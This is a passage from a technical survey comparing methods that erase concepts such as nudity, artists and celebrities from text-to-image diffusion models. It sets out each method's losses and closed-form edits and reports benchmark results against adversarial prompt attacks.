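Zhang and colleagues' answer was AdvUnlearn, which brought adversarial training to the text encoder. In each of 1,000 rounds, the method finds a version of the target prompt that still produces the unwanted content, then updates the encoder against it. The loss is

‖ε′(c\*) − [ε(∅) − η(ε(c\*) − ε(∅))]‖² + γ · average of ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖²

Here ε and ε′ are the noise predictions with the original and the new encoder, c\* is the difficult prompt, r is a prompt to preserve, and η and γ set the strength of the erasure and the preservation. The first term is ESD's loss, which reverses the guidance formula so that the prompt steers the image away from the target. The second term keeps the predictions for ordinary prompts close to the original ones. The U-Net stays fixed. For objects and styles, training only the encoder's first layer was enough, but for nudity,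 the attack success rate kept falling as more layers were trained.

AdvUnlearn lowered the attack success rate for nudity to 21.13%, with an FID of 19.34, while the CLIP score fell from 31.1 to 29.0. It did better on narrower targets, with success rates of 2% for Van Gogh and 6% for "church", compared with 36% and 60% for ESD on the U-Net. These attacks used prompts made of ordinary tokens. When Zhang and colleagues used embeddings from textual inversion instead, the success rates rose to 39.44% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 36% for "church".

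AdvUnlearn preserved 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model had removed any that might relate to the target. Without that filter, the attack success rate for nudity was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, while the CLIP score was only 0.3 points higher. Preserving prompts near the target therefore weakens the erasure, and AdvUnlearn resists attacks partly because it leaves those prompts unprotected. Raising the weight γ from 0.1 to 0.7 involved a similar trade-off, improving the CLIP score from 28.2 to 30.0 but increasing the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%.

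### Choosing where the target's vectors go

AdvUnlearn is slow because each update has to run the image network. Two later methods train on the text encoder's vectors alone, so their designers have to choose where the target's vectors should end up.

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, send them as far away as possible. For each unsafe prompt, their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), picks the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar. It then subtracts the "nudity" direction from that embedding to get a destination t. Training combines three losses:

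- **Erasure:** L_u = 1 − cos(u′, t)
- **Preservation:** L_s = [1 − cos(s′, s)] + [1 − cos(s′ + αn̂, s)]
- **Neutralisation:** L_n = 1 − cos(n′, e₀)

Ahn and Jung trained the text encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and left the image network fixed. The vectors u, s and n are the embeddings of an unsafe prompt, a safe prompt and the word "nudity", and a prime marks an embedding from the new encoder. The vector n̂ is n scaled to length 1, α is a scaling factor, and e₀ is the original embedding of an empty prompt. The total loss is 0.3·L_s + 0.7·(L_u + L_n).

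The second half of L_s gives a smaller loss to safe prompts that already lie close to "nudity", so training holds them in place less firmly. DES thus gives the least protection to the neighbouring concepts that an edit is most likely to damage. It also moves unsafe prompts to distant destinations, so little of the original request may survive. In one example, an adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox.

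DES does very well on the usual measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the average attack success rate over four adversarial sets from 78.04% to 0.52%, compared with 1.44% for AdvUnlearn. FID improved slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44, and the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52, compared with 23.82 for AdvUnlearn. DES's lead over AdvUnlearn against attacks almost disappears when the prompts are optimised against each edited model. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18.31% of the time against DES and 19.72% against AdvUnlearn.

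Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, try to limit the damage by changing very few weights. Earlier studies had traced visual attributes such as style to the first block of CLIP's text encoder, and found that complete meanings form only in the last blocks. Their method, HiRM, therefore trains only the first of the 12 blocks but applies the loss in the last one:

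L = (1/T) · Σ ‖h_t − c·g_t‖²

T is the number of tokens, h_t is the last block's vector for token t, g_t is its destination, and c sets the strength. The HiRM-R version uses random directions as destinations. The HiRM-S version takes them from a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. For nudity, it takes them from a nudity prompt with the nudity direction subtracted. The other 11 blocks and the image network stay fixed. HiRM has no loss term for other prompts.

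The choice of layer for the loss affects both how much nudity is removed and how far the CLIP score falls. With random destinations in the first block, the share of nude images on a subset of I2P fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 18.7. With the destinations in the last block, the share fell to 2.47% and the CLIP score to 30.1.

HiRM-S lowered the attack success rate from 67.90% to 3.30% on MMA-Diffusion and from 78.17% to 19.01% on UnlearnDiffAtk, while the CLIP score fell from 31.5 to 30.6. This seems to conflict with AdvUnlearn's result that retraining only the first layers is not enough to erase nudity. The difference may come from where the loss is applied, but the tests also differ, since the attack success rate on the unedited model was 100% in Zhang and colleagues' version of UnlearnDiffAtk.

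On UnlearnCanvas, HiRM-S removed 96.2% of both target styles and target objects, while a classifier still recognised 92.7% of other styles and 97.8% of other objects. Diff-QuickFix, an older closed-form edit to the same block, retained slightly more of both (93.9% and 98.4%), so HiRM's advantage is mainly in erasing nudity. HiRM's edits also combine poorly. When Lee and colleagues averaged separately trained edits for six styles, recognition of other styles fell to 65.6%.

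### Making two sets of prompts indistinguishable

TEA, from Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, does not set a destination for each vector. It only requires that embeddings of target prompts and anchor prompts become impossible to tell apart. The idea rests on a bound:

risk(target prompts) ≤ risk(anchor prompts) + ½D

The risk is the probability that an image shows the target. D measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two sets of embeddings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If the image network receives the same mix of embeddings from both sets, it must draw the target equally often for both, which means almost never, because anchor prompts almost never produce it. But training reduces D only for the kinds of prompts it includes, so the bound gives no guarantee for other kinds.

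For nudity, the training data are 50 target prompts, each with five anchors that keep the scene but remove the nudity. A small network called the discriminator looks at one token's vector at a time and estimates the probability p that it came from a target prompt. The encoder and the discriminator take turns to train, and the encoder's loss is

0.5 · average of [−log(1 − p)] + 1.0 · average of [1 − cos(a′, a)]

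The first average covers the tokens of target prompts and is small when the discriminator classifies them as anchors. The second covers the tokens of anchor prompts and keeps their new vectors a′ close to the originals a. Training updates the encoder's blocks but not its table of initial token vectors or the image network.

TEA applies the first term to every token except padding. When Farashah and colleagues limited it to the words that name the concept, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 1.20% to 28.30%. This fits the earlier finding that encoders spread a concept across the other words in a prompt. However, the narrower edit left images matching their prompts slightly better, with a CLIP score of 30.88 instead of 30.65.

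### One encoder in several image models

A retrained encoder can work in any image model that uses the same original encoder. Zhang and colleagues moved AdvUnlearn's encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three other models without further training. The attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20% in version 1.5. It fell less in two customised models, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. FID rose by two to five points in each of the three models.

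FLUX.1-dev is a harder case because it has two text encoders, CLIP for the pooled embedding and T5 for the per-token vectors. Replacing only CLIP with HiRM-R's version lowered the attack success rate on one Ring-A-Bell set from 88.42% to 37.89% and left the CLIP score unchanged. The drop is large given that T5 still conveyed the unedited prompt.

Farashah and colleagues replaced both of FLUX's encoders with ones they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the average attack success rate over three adversarial sets fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining successes were false alarms in which NudeNet had flagged clothed people. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate after erasure was 48.10% when measured with NudeNet but 16.46% with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety. The FLUX tests measured only attack success, so the effect on permitted prompts is unknown.

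DES trains FLUX's text encoders directly and lowered the average over four sets from 56.38% to 8.86%. Its advertised training time of 90 seconds applies only to the smaller CLIP encoder. The larger T5 encoder took 160 minutes for each of two passes through the data on Ahn and Jung's hardware.

Because text encoders are easy to swap, users can also put the original back, which is Bui's objection to editing them in open models. One partial remedy is to edit the image network as well. On the same Ring-A-Bell set, attacks on FLUX succeeded 41.05% of the time after erasure with ESD alone and 12.63% of the time after Lee and colleagues added HiRM-R's encoder. Restoring the original encoder would still undo HiRM's edit.

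### The cost to other prompts

Every prompt passes through a retrained encoder's changed weights, whereas Semantic Surgery uses a threshold to spare permitted prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Farashah and colleagues compared three retrained encoders with UCE, which edits the key and value weights. They did not include HiRM.

| Method | Average ASR for nudity, three adversarial sets | CLIP score on COCO after erasing nudity | Change in other artists' images after erasing Van Gogh | Training or editing time |
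|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.58% | 31.45 | n/a | n/a |
| UCE | 43.36% | 31.28 | 0.05 | about 2 seconds |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 29.17 | 0.22 | about 15 hours |
| DES | 1.18% | 30.48 | 0.12 | about 90 seconds |
| TEA | 1.14% | 30.72 | 0.18 | about 5 seconds |

The fourth column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. The three encoders have far better coverage than UCE, but they change other artists' images two to four times as much. DES changes those images the least of the three, partly because it erases less. It changes the Van Gogh images by only 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the other two.

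Erasing more targets also does more damage to other concepts. After TEA erased one celebrity, a face classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 89.7% of images, almost the same as the original model's 89.8%, but this fell to 82.6% after TEA erased ten. GLoCE, which adds small modules to the image network that switch on only for the target, kept recognition of the others close to the original level. But it left the ten erased celebrities recognisable in 5.2% of their images, compared with under 1% for TEA, and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE, compared with 4% against TEA.

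Erasure can degrade even concepts that seem far from the target. Lee and colleagues took a U-Net from which another method had erased 50 celebrities and paired it with a text encoder that HiRM-S had retrained to erase nudity. Recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept fell from 88.48% to 79.30%, although the encoder's training had nothing to do with faces.

Ahn and Jung's tests on violence suggest the same thing. With AdvUnlearn, the share of unsafe images generated for I2P's violence prompts fell from 41.93% to 9.26%. AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score were identical to those in the nudity tests, so Ahn and Jung probably used the encoder trained to erase nudity. If so, most of the violence disappeared as a side effect, and permitted concepts may have disappeared too.

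## Editing attention maps and the weights that read the text

Other methods leave the text encoder unchanged and modify cross-attention. Some lower the attention from image locations to the target concept's tokens, while others edit the key and value weights, W_K and W_V.

### Lowering the attention paid to a word

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains Stable Diffusion to stop attending to the target's name. The method needs a few pictures of the target, real or generated. Each training step adds noise to one of them, runs the U-Net on it with a prompt that names the target, and collects the attention maps for the target's tokens from every cross-attention layer. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of these maps, so it reaches zero only when no image location attends to those tokens. About 35 steps, or around 30 seconds, are enough for some concepts. Training only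 the cross-attention layers was safer than training the whole U-Net, which sometimes stopped producing usable images before the target was erased.

The loss has no anchor, so it doesn't determine what appears in the target's place. Attention weights add up to one, so attention taken from the target goes to other tokens. In the earlier example, a location gave 0.7 of its attention to "dog", 0.2 to "brown" and 0.1 to the rest. If the share for "dog" falls to zero and the other scores stay the same, "brown" rises to 0.67 and the rest to 0.33. The replacement can be hard to predict. After the method erased "naked", one picture of a naked man became a group of smiling women.

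Redistributing attention doesn't help if the other tokens also carry information about the target. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-text vector from the same prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Suppressing attention only to the word "puppy" doesn't remove the information in the other tokens.

Lu and colleagues also tested Forget-Me-Not on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, erasing one at a time. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 97.0% of images, compared with 98.6% for the unedited model. Forget-Me-Not can need separate tuning for each concept, which may partly explain the poor result. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) suppresses attention for a different purpose, lowering the attention scores of chosen tokens during generation to stop a model from reproducing images it memorised in training.

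### MACE: cleaning the other words first

MACE first changes the keys and values of the words around the target, leaving out the target's own tokens. If the target is "airplane", it pairs each prompt that mentions an airplane with a copy that says "sky" instead. It then calculates new key and value weights that give each surrounding word in the first prompt the key and value it has in the second. UCE uses the same kind of calculation, which is derived in the next part.

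It then suppresses attention to those tokens, but only in the parts of the image where the target appears. The unedited model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation model outlines the target in each. Training minimises

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map of a target token, M is a mask that equals 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Training leaves the main weights fixed and adjusts a LoRA module for each target, a small low-rank matrix that MACE adds to them. A final calculation merges the modules into one set of weights.

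MACE trains mainly on the later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a vague outline that could become anyone, including Paul Wesley, so training on those steps could affect portraits of both.

Lu and colleagues tested the parts of MACE by erasing 100 celebrities. The first stage alone left them recognisable in 67.8% of images. The full method lowered this to 4.3%, while a face classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 84.6% of images, compared with 93.9% for the unedited model. Without the focus on later denoising steps, the erased celebrities were recognisable in 18.7% of images and the others in 61.8%. Simply averaging the LoRA modules removed almost every target but left the other celebrities recognisable in only 32.2% of images.

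The values were much more sensitive to training than the keys. Fifty steps on the values alone cut recognition of the other celebrities to 38.7%, while fifty on the keys alone left it at 80.5%. Five steps on the values erased and preserved almost exactly as much as fifty on the keys.

### UCE: solving for the weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip training altogether. Their method, UCE, calculates the new weights in one go from two lists, an erase set and a preserve set. Let W₀ be an original matrix (W_K or W_V) and W its replacement. Each target has a text vector cᵢ and an anchor vector aᵢ, and each concept to preserve has a vector pⱼ. UCE looks for the W that minimises

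Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀aᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the new matrix gives each target the key or value that its anchor used to have, and the second is small when the preserved concepts keep their old keys and values. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use an empty prompt as the anchor.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σᵢ (Wcᵢ − W₀aᵢ)cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ (Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ)pⱼᵀ = 0

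Moving the terms that contain W to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

W = (Σᵢ W₀aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The left bracket pairs each input with its intended output, and the right one corrects for overlap between the inputs. The right bracket can be inverted only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the embedding space. UCE therefore includes a weak preservation term along every coordinate axis, which adds λW₀ to the left bracket and λI to the right one. TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions (such as that roses are red), is the special case with these terms and no preserve set.

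UCE's results depend heavily on the preserve set. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on COCO fell only from 31.3 to 30.1, but with 500 erased it fell to 21.1. When Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, the score fell to 19.2 and FID rose to 77.7, compared with 15.1 in Gandikota and colleagues' test. The difference probably arose because Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 artists, while Lu and colleagues apparently preserved 100. In another test that erased ten artists, artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged only when UCE preserved at least 500 others.

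UCE is still a common baseline because its formula works for any linear layer that processes text. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it for this reason, but excludes MACE as computationally intensive and unsuitable for autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE with repeated updates that produce a sparse matrix, where most entries are zero.

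### Why the edit reaches other concepts

With a single target c and anchor a, the solution simplifies. Let N be the matrix in the right bracket, including λI. The change to the output for any input x is then

(W − W₀)x = (cᵀN⁻¹x) · W₀(a − c)

The factor W₀(a − c) is the step from the target's old output to the anchor's, and it is the same for every input. Only the number cᵀN⁻¹x depends on x. It measures how much x overlaps with the target after N⁻¹ has reduced the weight of directions used by the listed concepts. The edit therefore pushes every word that overlaps with "weapon" towards the anchor for "weapon", regardless of what the word means or whether the prompt is about weapons.

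Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (CVPR 2026) that this also applies to the preserve set. If a preserved concept's overlap with the target is at least some fraction of the target's overlap with itself, the preserved concept's output moves at least that fraction as far as the target's. Least squares minimises the total error, so it allows some error on the preserved concepts to fit the target better.

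Their remedy, Double Projections (DP), makes preservation a strict condition. The first projection chooses the anchor by projecting the target onto the span of some safe concepts, although in most of their tests they used a single chosen anchor, as UCE does. The second requires that (W − W₀)p = 0 for every preserved concept p. If c⊥ is the part of the target at right angles to all the preserved vectors, the smallest change that satisfies the condition and sends the target to its anchor is

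W − W₀ = W₀(a − c) c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

The example used for PARSE shows the difference. Let "weapon" be (0.6, 0.8), "tool" be (0, 1), and "kitchen knife", which is on neither list, be (0.28, 0.96). The table shows how far each output moves when λ = 0.25, as a percentage of the distance from the old output for "weapon" to the anchor's output.

| Edit | "weapon" | "tool" | "kitchen knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
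| UCE, nothing preserved | 80% | 64% | 75% |
| UCE, "tool" preserved | 66% | 22% | 44% |
| DP, "tool" preserved | 100% | 0% | 47% |

Preserving "tool" in UCE protects it only partly and weakens the erasure. DP erases "weapon" fully and leaves "tool" unchanged, but it moves the output for the unlisted concept "kitchen knife" slightly more than UCE does. This side effect grows as the target gets closer to the preserved concepts, because c⊥ shrinks and the formula divides by its squared length. If "weapon" were (0.1, 0.995), the output for "kitchen knife" would move by 280% of that distance. If the target lay within the span of the preserved concepts, c⊥ would be zero and no edit could satisfy both conditions.

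### Double Projections in practice

Zhang and colleagues compared DP with four older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn. ConceptPrune removes neurons linked to the target, and AGE uses adversarial training. The table gives averages over the ten classes.

| Method | Target still recognised | Fall in accuracy on the other nine classes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
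| Unedited | 85.9% | n/a | n/a |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points | 11.2 minutes |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points | 6.2 minutes |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points | 91.4 minutes |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 7.2 seconds |
| DP | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 7.4 seconds |

UCE erased two classes less completely than its average suggests. After erasure, the classifier still recognised "golf ball" in 56% of images and "cassette player" in 12%, but no other class in more than 6%. Zhang and colleagues traced this to UCE's code, which edits only the last token of a phrase. That works for "Van Gogh", where the last word carries most of the meaning. But with "sphere" as the anchor for "golf ball", the edited model treats the phrase as something like "golf sphere", which still describes a golf ball. With "box" as the anchor for "cassette player", the word "cassette" keeps its old meaning.

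Editing every token helped. Zhang and colleagues report that recognition of "golf ball" fell from 12% to 2%, but the 12% matches their earlier figure for "cassette player", so they may have confused the two classes. The same change reduced the damage to other classes from 20.8 to 16.2 points, a figure that also belongs to "cassette player". When DP erased "cassette player", the damage to other classes was 3.3 points. Failing to edit every token therefore explains the weak erasure but little of the harm to other concepts.

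Gandikota and colleagues had reported much better results for UCE, with "cassette player" recognised in 0.0% of images and "golf ball" in 0.8%. The tests differ in several ways, including how they scored cassette players. The newer test counted labels such as "tape player" as correct and recognised a cassette player in 78% of the unedited model's images, compared with only 15.6% in the earlier test. For golf balls, the choice of anchor seems a more likely cause of the gap in results.

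DP preserves the listed vectors exactly, yet accuracy on the other classes still fell by 2.4 points. The vector for "church" changes with the word's position in the prompt and the words before it, so the image network never reads quite the vector that DP protected. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by editing the text encoder's embedding layer, before the encoder adds position or context. With DP, targets remained recognisable in 1.0% of images and accuracy on other classes fell by 0.6 points; with UCE, the figures were 23.9% and 2.2 points. (Their text gives UCE's fall in accuracy as 23.9 points, which is its figure for the targets.) As with other edits to the text encoder, a user can undo this edit by restoring the original encoder.

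They also erased "cassette player" from FLUX and checked seven other classes, including mountain bikes, elephants and loudspeakers. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points with DP and 4.4 with UCE, and recognition of loudspeakers rose slightly with both. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't make clear whether those seven classes were in the preserve set. If they were, the result would not show how DP affects neighbours outside that set.

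### TRCE: meaning first, then the picture

UCE and DP both need a word or phrase to erase. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) targets prompts that suggest sexual or violent content without naming it. Its first stage applies UCE's formula to the end-of-text vector, which summarises the whole prompt. A language model lists synonyms for the target and safe opposites of it, such as "a person wearing clothes" for nudity, and TRCE puts both into the same sentence templates. The new weights then map the end-of-text vector of each unsafe prompt to that of its safe counterpart. Because a prompt's end-of-text vectors are nearly identical, TRCE uses only the first in the calculation.

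Chen and colleagues leave the keywords out of the erase set because remapping many of them quickly damages the model's other knowledge. They also leave out the start-of-text vector, which strongly affects an image's composition. But the keywords still pass through the edited matrices, so their keys and values change to the extent that the keyword vectors overlap with the end-of-text vectors used in the calculation.

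The second stage deals with unsafe content that the first leaves behind. The original model first generates images from unsafe prompts, and TRCE saves the noisy latents from the first half of the denoising steps. For each one, the original model also makes two predictions with the guidance formula, f_safe from the safe prompt and f_unsafe from the unsafe one. TRCE then trains the edited model's prediction ε̂ to minimise

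max(‖ε̂ − f_safe‖² − ‖ε̂ − f_unsafe‖² + m, 0)

The loss is zero when the prediction is closer to the safe version than to the unsafe one by at least the margin m. Training changes only the self-attention layers and the query matrices, which process image features, so the edit does not depend on recognising particular words. A second loss keeps the predictions for an empty prompt close to the original ones.

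TRCE thus changes the early steps that MACE tries to protect. MACE's choice suits erasing one of two actors named Paul, because their images share an early outline and only the later details distinguish them. TRCE's choice suits erasing nudity, which may already be present in the early outline. But changing the early steps could also damage images of clothed figures, swimmers or classical statues, which may begin with similar outlines, and a loss that protects only the empty prompt does nothing specific to preserve them.

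### Concept Pinpoint Eraser and the limits of linear edits

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that the problem extends beyond UCE. Any edit confined to W_K and W_V amounts to adding a linear module, because it changes the key or value for an input x by ΔW·x, where ΔW is the change in the matrix.

They prove an upper bound on how much a cross-attention layer's output can change, based on the sizes of the changes to its keys and values. Erasing a target therefore requires a large change to its keys, values or both. For every other concept, keeping both changes small guarantees that the output stays close to the original.

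The second step asks how small the changes can be for other concepts. Lee and colleagues assume that the token vectors of these concepts form clusters, with each cluster spread equally in all directions around its centre μ. Then

average of ‖ΔW·x‖² = σ²‖ΔW‖² + average of ‖ΔW·μ‖²

where σ² is the average spread of the clusters. A careful edit can make the last term zero by leaving every cluster's centre unchanged, which is roughly what DP does for its preserve set. The first term remains, and it grows with the size of the edit. Stronger erasure thus tends to weaken the guarantee for everything else.

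This argument doesn't prove that linear edits must fail, because its first step gives only an upper bound. A large change in keys and values may still have little effect on the picture. The argument also depends on the assumption of equal spread. If permitted concepts hardly vary in some directions, an edit confined to those directions could be large and still barely affect those concepts. The argument is strongest where permitted concepts vary along the same directions as the target, as neighbouring concepts often do.

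Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) replaces ΔW·E, the change for a whole text embedding E, with ΔW·E·f(E), where the gate f is a small nonlinear network. Ideally, f(E) leaves the change intact when the prompt contains the target and reduces it to zero otherwise. The gate uses attention between the prompt's tokens, so it can respond to "Bill" next to "Clinton" and ignore "Bill" next to "Murray". Every layer shares the same gate, and each target adds less than 0.01% to the model's parameters. With several targets, CPE applies only the module with the highest gate value for each token.

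Training pushes the target's keys and values to the anchor's and slightly beyond. A second loss keeps the module's output near zero for similar concepts that the model should keep. CPE selects these concepts from a language model's list and varies them by adding noise and blending pairs. It also alternates between searching for embeddings that bring the target back and retraining the module to resist them.

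Lee and colleagues compared CPE with the earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table's second and third columns come from a test that erased 50 celebrities, and the fourth comes from one that erased 100 artists.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | 100 other celebrities recognised | The same 100 recognised after erasing artists | Nudity detections on I2P | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR for nudity |
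|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 743 | not given |
| Forget-Me-Not | 60.0% | 56.0% | 86.5% | 424 | 97.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% | 3.7% | 182 | 79.6% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 111 | 66.9% |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 40 | 30.3% |

The fourth column shows that the model could seldom produce a recognisable celebrity after MACE erased 100 artists, although it still could after MACE erased 50 other celebrities. Lee and colleagues explain that MACE had used the surviving celebrities as concepts to preserve in the celebrity test. The good result in that test shows that the preserve set works, but not that the edit leaves unlisted concepts alone. AdvUnlearn did better than CPE against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, holding its success rate to 21.1%.

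Lee and colleagues tested the gate by removing it and keeping the rest of the training. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 0.4% to 9.8%, and recognition of the others fell from 88.3% to 84.0%. The CLIP score for artistic styles, which CPE had kept at the original level of 29.0, fell to 25.6. These results support using a nonlinear edit, but the version without the gate also had fewer parameters and a very low-rank ΔW, so a better linear edit might have come closer to CPE's results.

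*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that CPE has to train a separate gate for each target concept. AdaVD avoids training by editing the value vectors during generation.

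## Removing a concept's direction from attention values

An edit can also depend on the prompt without a trained gate like CPE's. In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce AdaVD (Adaptive Value Decomposer), which changes the value vectors in every cross-attention layer and leaves the prompt and the weights alone. They chose values over keys to change an image's content but not its layout. An online service can add a new target within seconds, though anyone who runs an open model can leave the edit out.

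### How AdaVD works

AdaVD encodes the target's name and keeps only the vector of its last word, such as "Gogh" for "Van Gogh", since that vector also reflects the earlier words. Each layer's W_V then turns it into a value vector t, which stands for the target in that layer. When a prompt arrives, AdaVD replaces the value v of every token except the start-of-text token with

v′ = v − δ · (t·v / t·t) · t

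The part after δ is the component of v along t. With δ = 1, the formula removes exactly that component, as SAFREE's first projection does for text embeddings.

Wang and colleagues found that full removal sometimes damaged permitted images. They therefore made δ depend on how closely the token's value points in the target's direction:

δ = s / (1 + e^(−p(cos(t, v) − ε)))

For characters, styles and celebrities, they set s = 2, p = 100 and ε = 0.93, so δ rises steeply from 0.09 at a cosine of 0.90 to 1 at 0.93 and 1.9 at 0.96. A token that points almost exactly along t loses about twice its component along t, which leaves roughly the same amount in the opposite direction. The cosine between "Mickey" and "Snoopy" is 0.65, high enough for a plain projection to do damage, but at that value δ is practically zero.

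With several targets, AdaVD first converts their value vectors into perpendicular directions so that it removes any shared part only once. Each target still has its own δ.

### Is the operation linear?

AdaVD's edit is not linear, because δ depends on v. If δ were fixed, editing the sum of two vectors would give the same result as editing each one and adding the results. Suppose t is (1, 0). AdaVD turns (1, 0) into about (−1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the edited vectors add up to about (−1, 1). But the original vectors add up to (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with t, so AdaVD leaves that sum unchanged.

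The whole operation is therefore nonlinear, so the argument against linear edits that Lee and colleagues made for CPE doesn't apply to it. The rule for when to edit is still simple, because AdaVD acts strongly only on values within about 22 degrees of a single direction. This matters for the claim in *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) that AdaVD cannot separate "weapon" from "tool".

### What AdaVD achieves

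Wang and colleagues compared AdaVD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several older methods, including MACE and SPM. SPM trains a small add-on module for each target. The table shows three of their tests. The CLIP scores are for prompts that ask for the erased concept, so lower is better. FID here measures how much images of a permitted concept differ from the unedited model's images of it.

| Method | Snoopy erased: CLIP score | FID for Mickey Mouse | Van Gogh erased: CLIP score | FID for Picasso | Bruce Lee erased: CLIP score | FID for Tom Cruise |
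|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.51 | n/a | 29.21 | n/a | 30.77 | n/a |
| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 27.74 | 65.77 | 25.04 | 71.20 |
| SPM | 23.89 | 33.06 | 24.78 | 62.25 | 27.75 | 28.54 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 24.87 | 6.82 | 20.67 | 13.11 |

AdaVD erases about as well as the best other methods and changes permitted images far less. Much of this selectivity seems to come from the threshold ε. In Wang and colleagues' examples, lowering ε to 0.6 visibly changed pictures of Mickey Mouse when the target was Snoopy.

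AdaVD took 22 seconds to erase ten concepts and generate ten images, while MACE took 544. AdaVD also worked in example images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, but Wang and colleagues give no scores for those models.

The same threshold can also let the target through. With "Van Gogh" as the target, AdaVD failed on a prompt that mentioned both his style and "The Starry Night", because the painting's title brings the style back. Adding "Starry Night" as a second target solved the problem, and so did doubling s. Doubling s does almost nothing to tokens well below the threshold, so it probably works by pushing tokens already past the threshold further in the opposite direction.

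### CARE: keeping what the neighbours share

The value vector for "Snoopy" includes whatever Snoopy has in common with other cartoon characters, so removing the whole vector may affect them too. Saha and colleagues criticize AdaVD for this, and PARSE avoids the problem by removing only directions at right angles to the protected ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) proposes a softer version called CARE, which still uses t to set how strongly each token is edited but removes a different direction.

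CARE takes M concepts to protect, six by default, and makes their value vectors the rows of a matrix B. It then calculates

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

and uses d in place of t in the subtraction:

v′ = v − δ · (d·v / d·d) · d

BᵀB/M is large in the directions that the protected concepts use heavily, so multiplying by the inverse shrinks those parts of t the most. The number γ controls how strong this effect is. When γ is very large, d points the same way as t and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t perpendicular to every protected concept, and the edit leaves their value vectors unchanged.

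As in the earlier examples, let "weapon" be (0.6, 0.8) and the protected concept "tool" be (0, 1). With δ fixed at 1, removing the "weapon" direction erases "weapon" completely but moves "tool" by 0.80. CARE with γ = 0.2 moves "tool" by only 0.22, but "weapon" keeps 65% of its length.

Upman and colleagues repeated AdaVD's tests with CARE and copied the other methods' scores from Wang and colleagues. CARE improved most clearly on AdaVD when erasing celebrities. With Bruce Lee erased, the CLIP score for his name was 18.42, compared with AdaVD's 20.67, and FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89, compared with 13.11. The improvement was smaller for Van Gogh, whose CLIP score dropped from 24.87 to 23.63. FID for Caravaggio dropped from 6.84 to 4.80, but FID for Andy Warhol rose slightly. CARE adds only 0.7% to the time per image. It was weaker than AdaVD at erasing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, leaving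 Mickey's CLIP score at 22.55, compared with AdaVD's 19.93.

The results for erasing Snoopy alone are harder to interpret. FID improved for all five permitted concepts, including Mickey Mouse (from 5.72 to 4.43) and SpongeBob (from 8.56 to 7.42). But several of their CLIP scores, listed in the appendix, fell sharply. With AdaVD, Mickey scored 26.53 and SpongeBob 27.25, almost the same as in the unedited model. With CARE, they scored 23.92 and 22.74.

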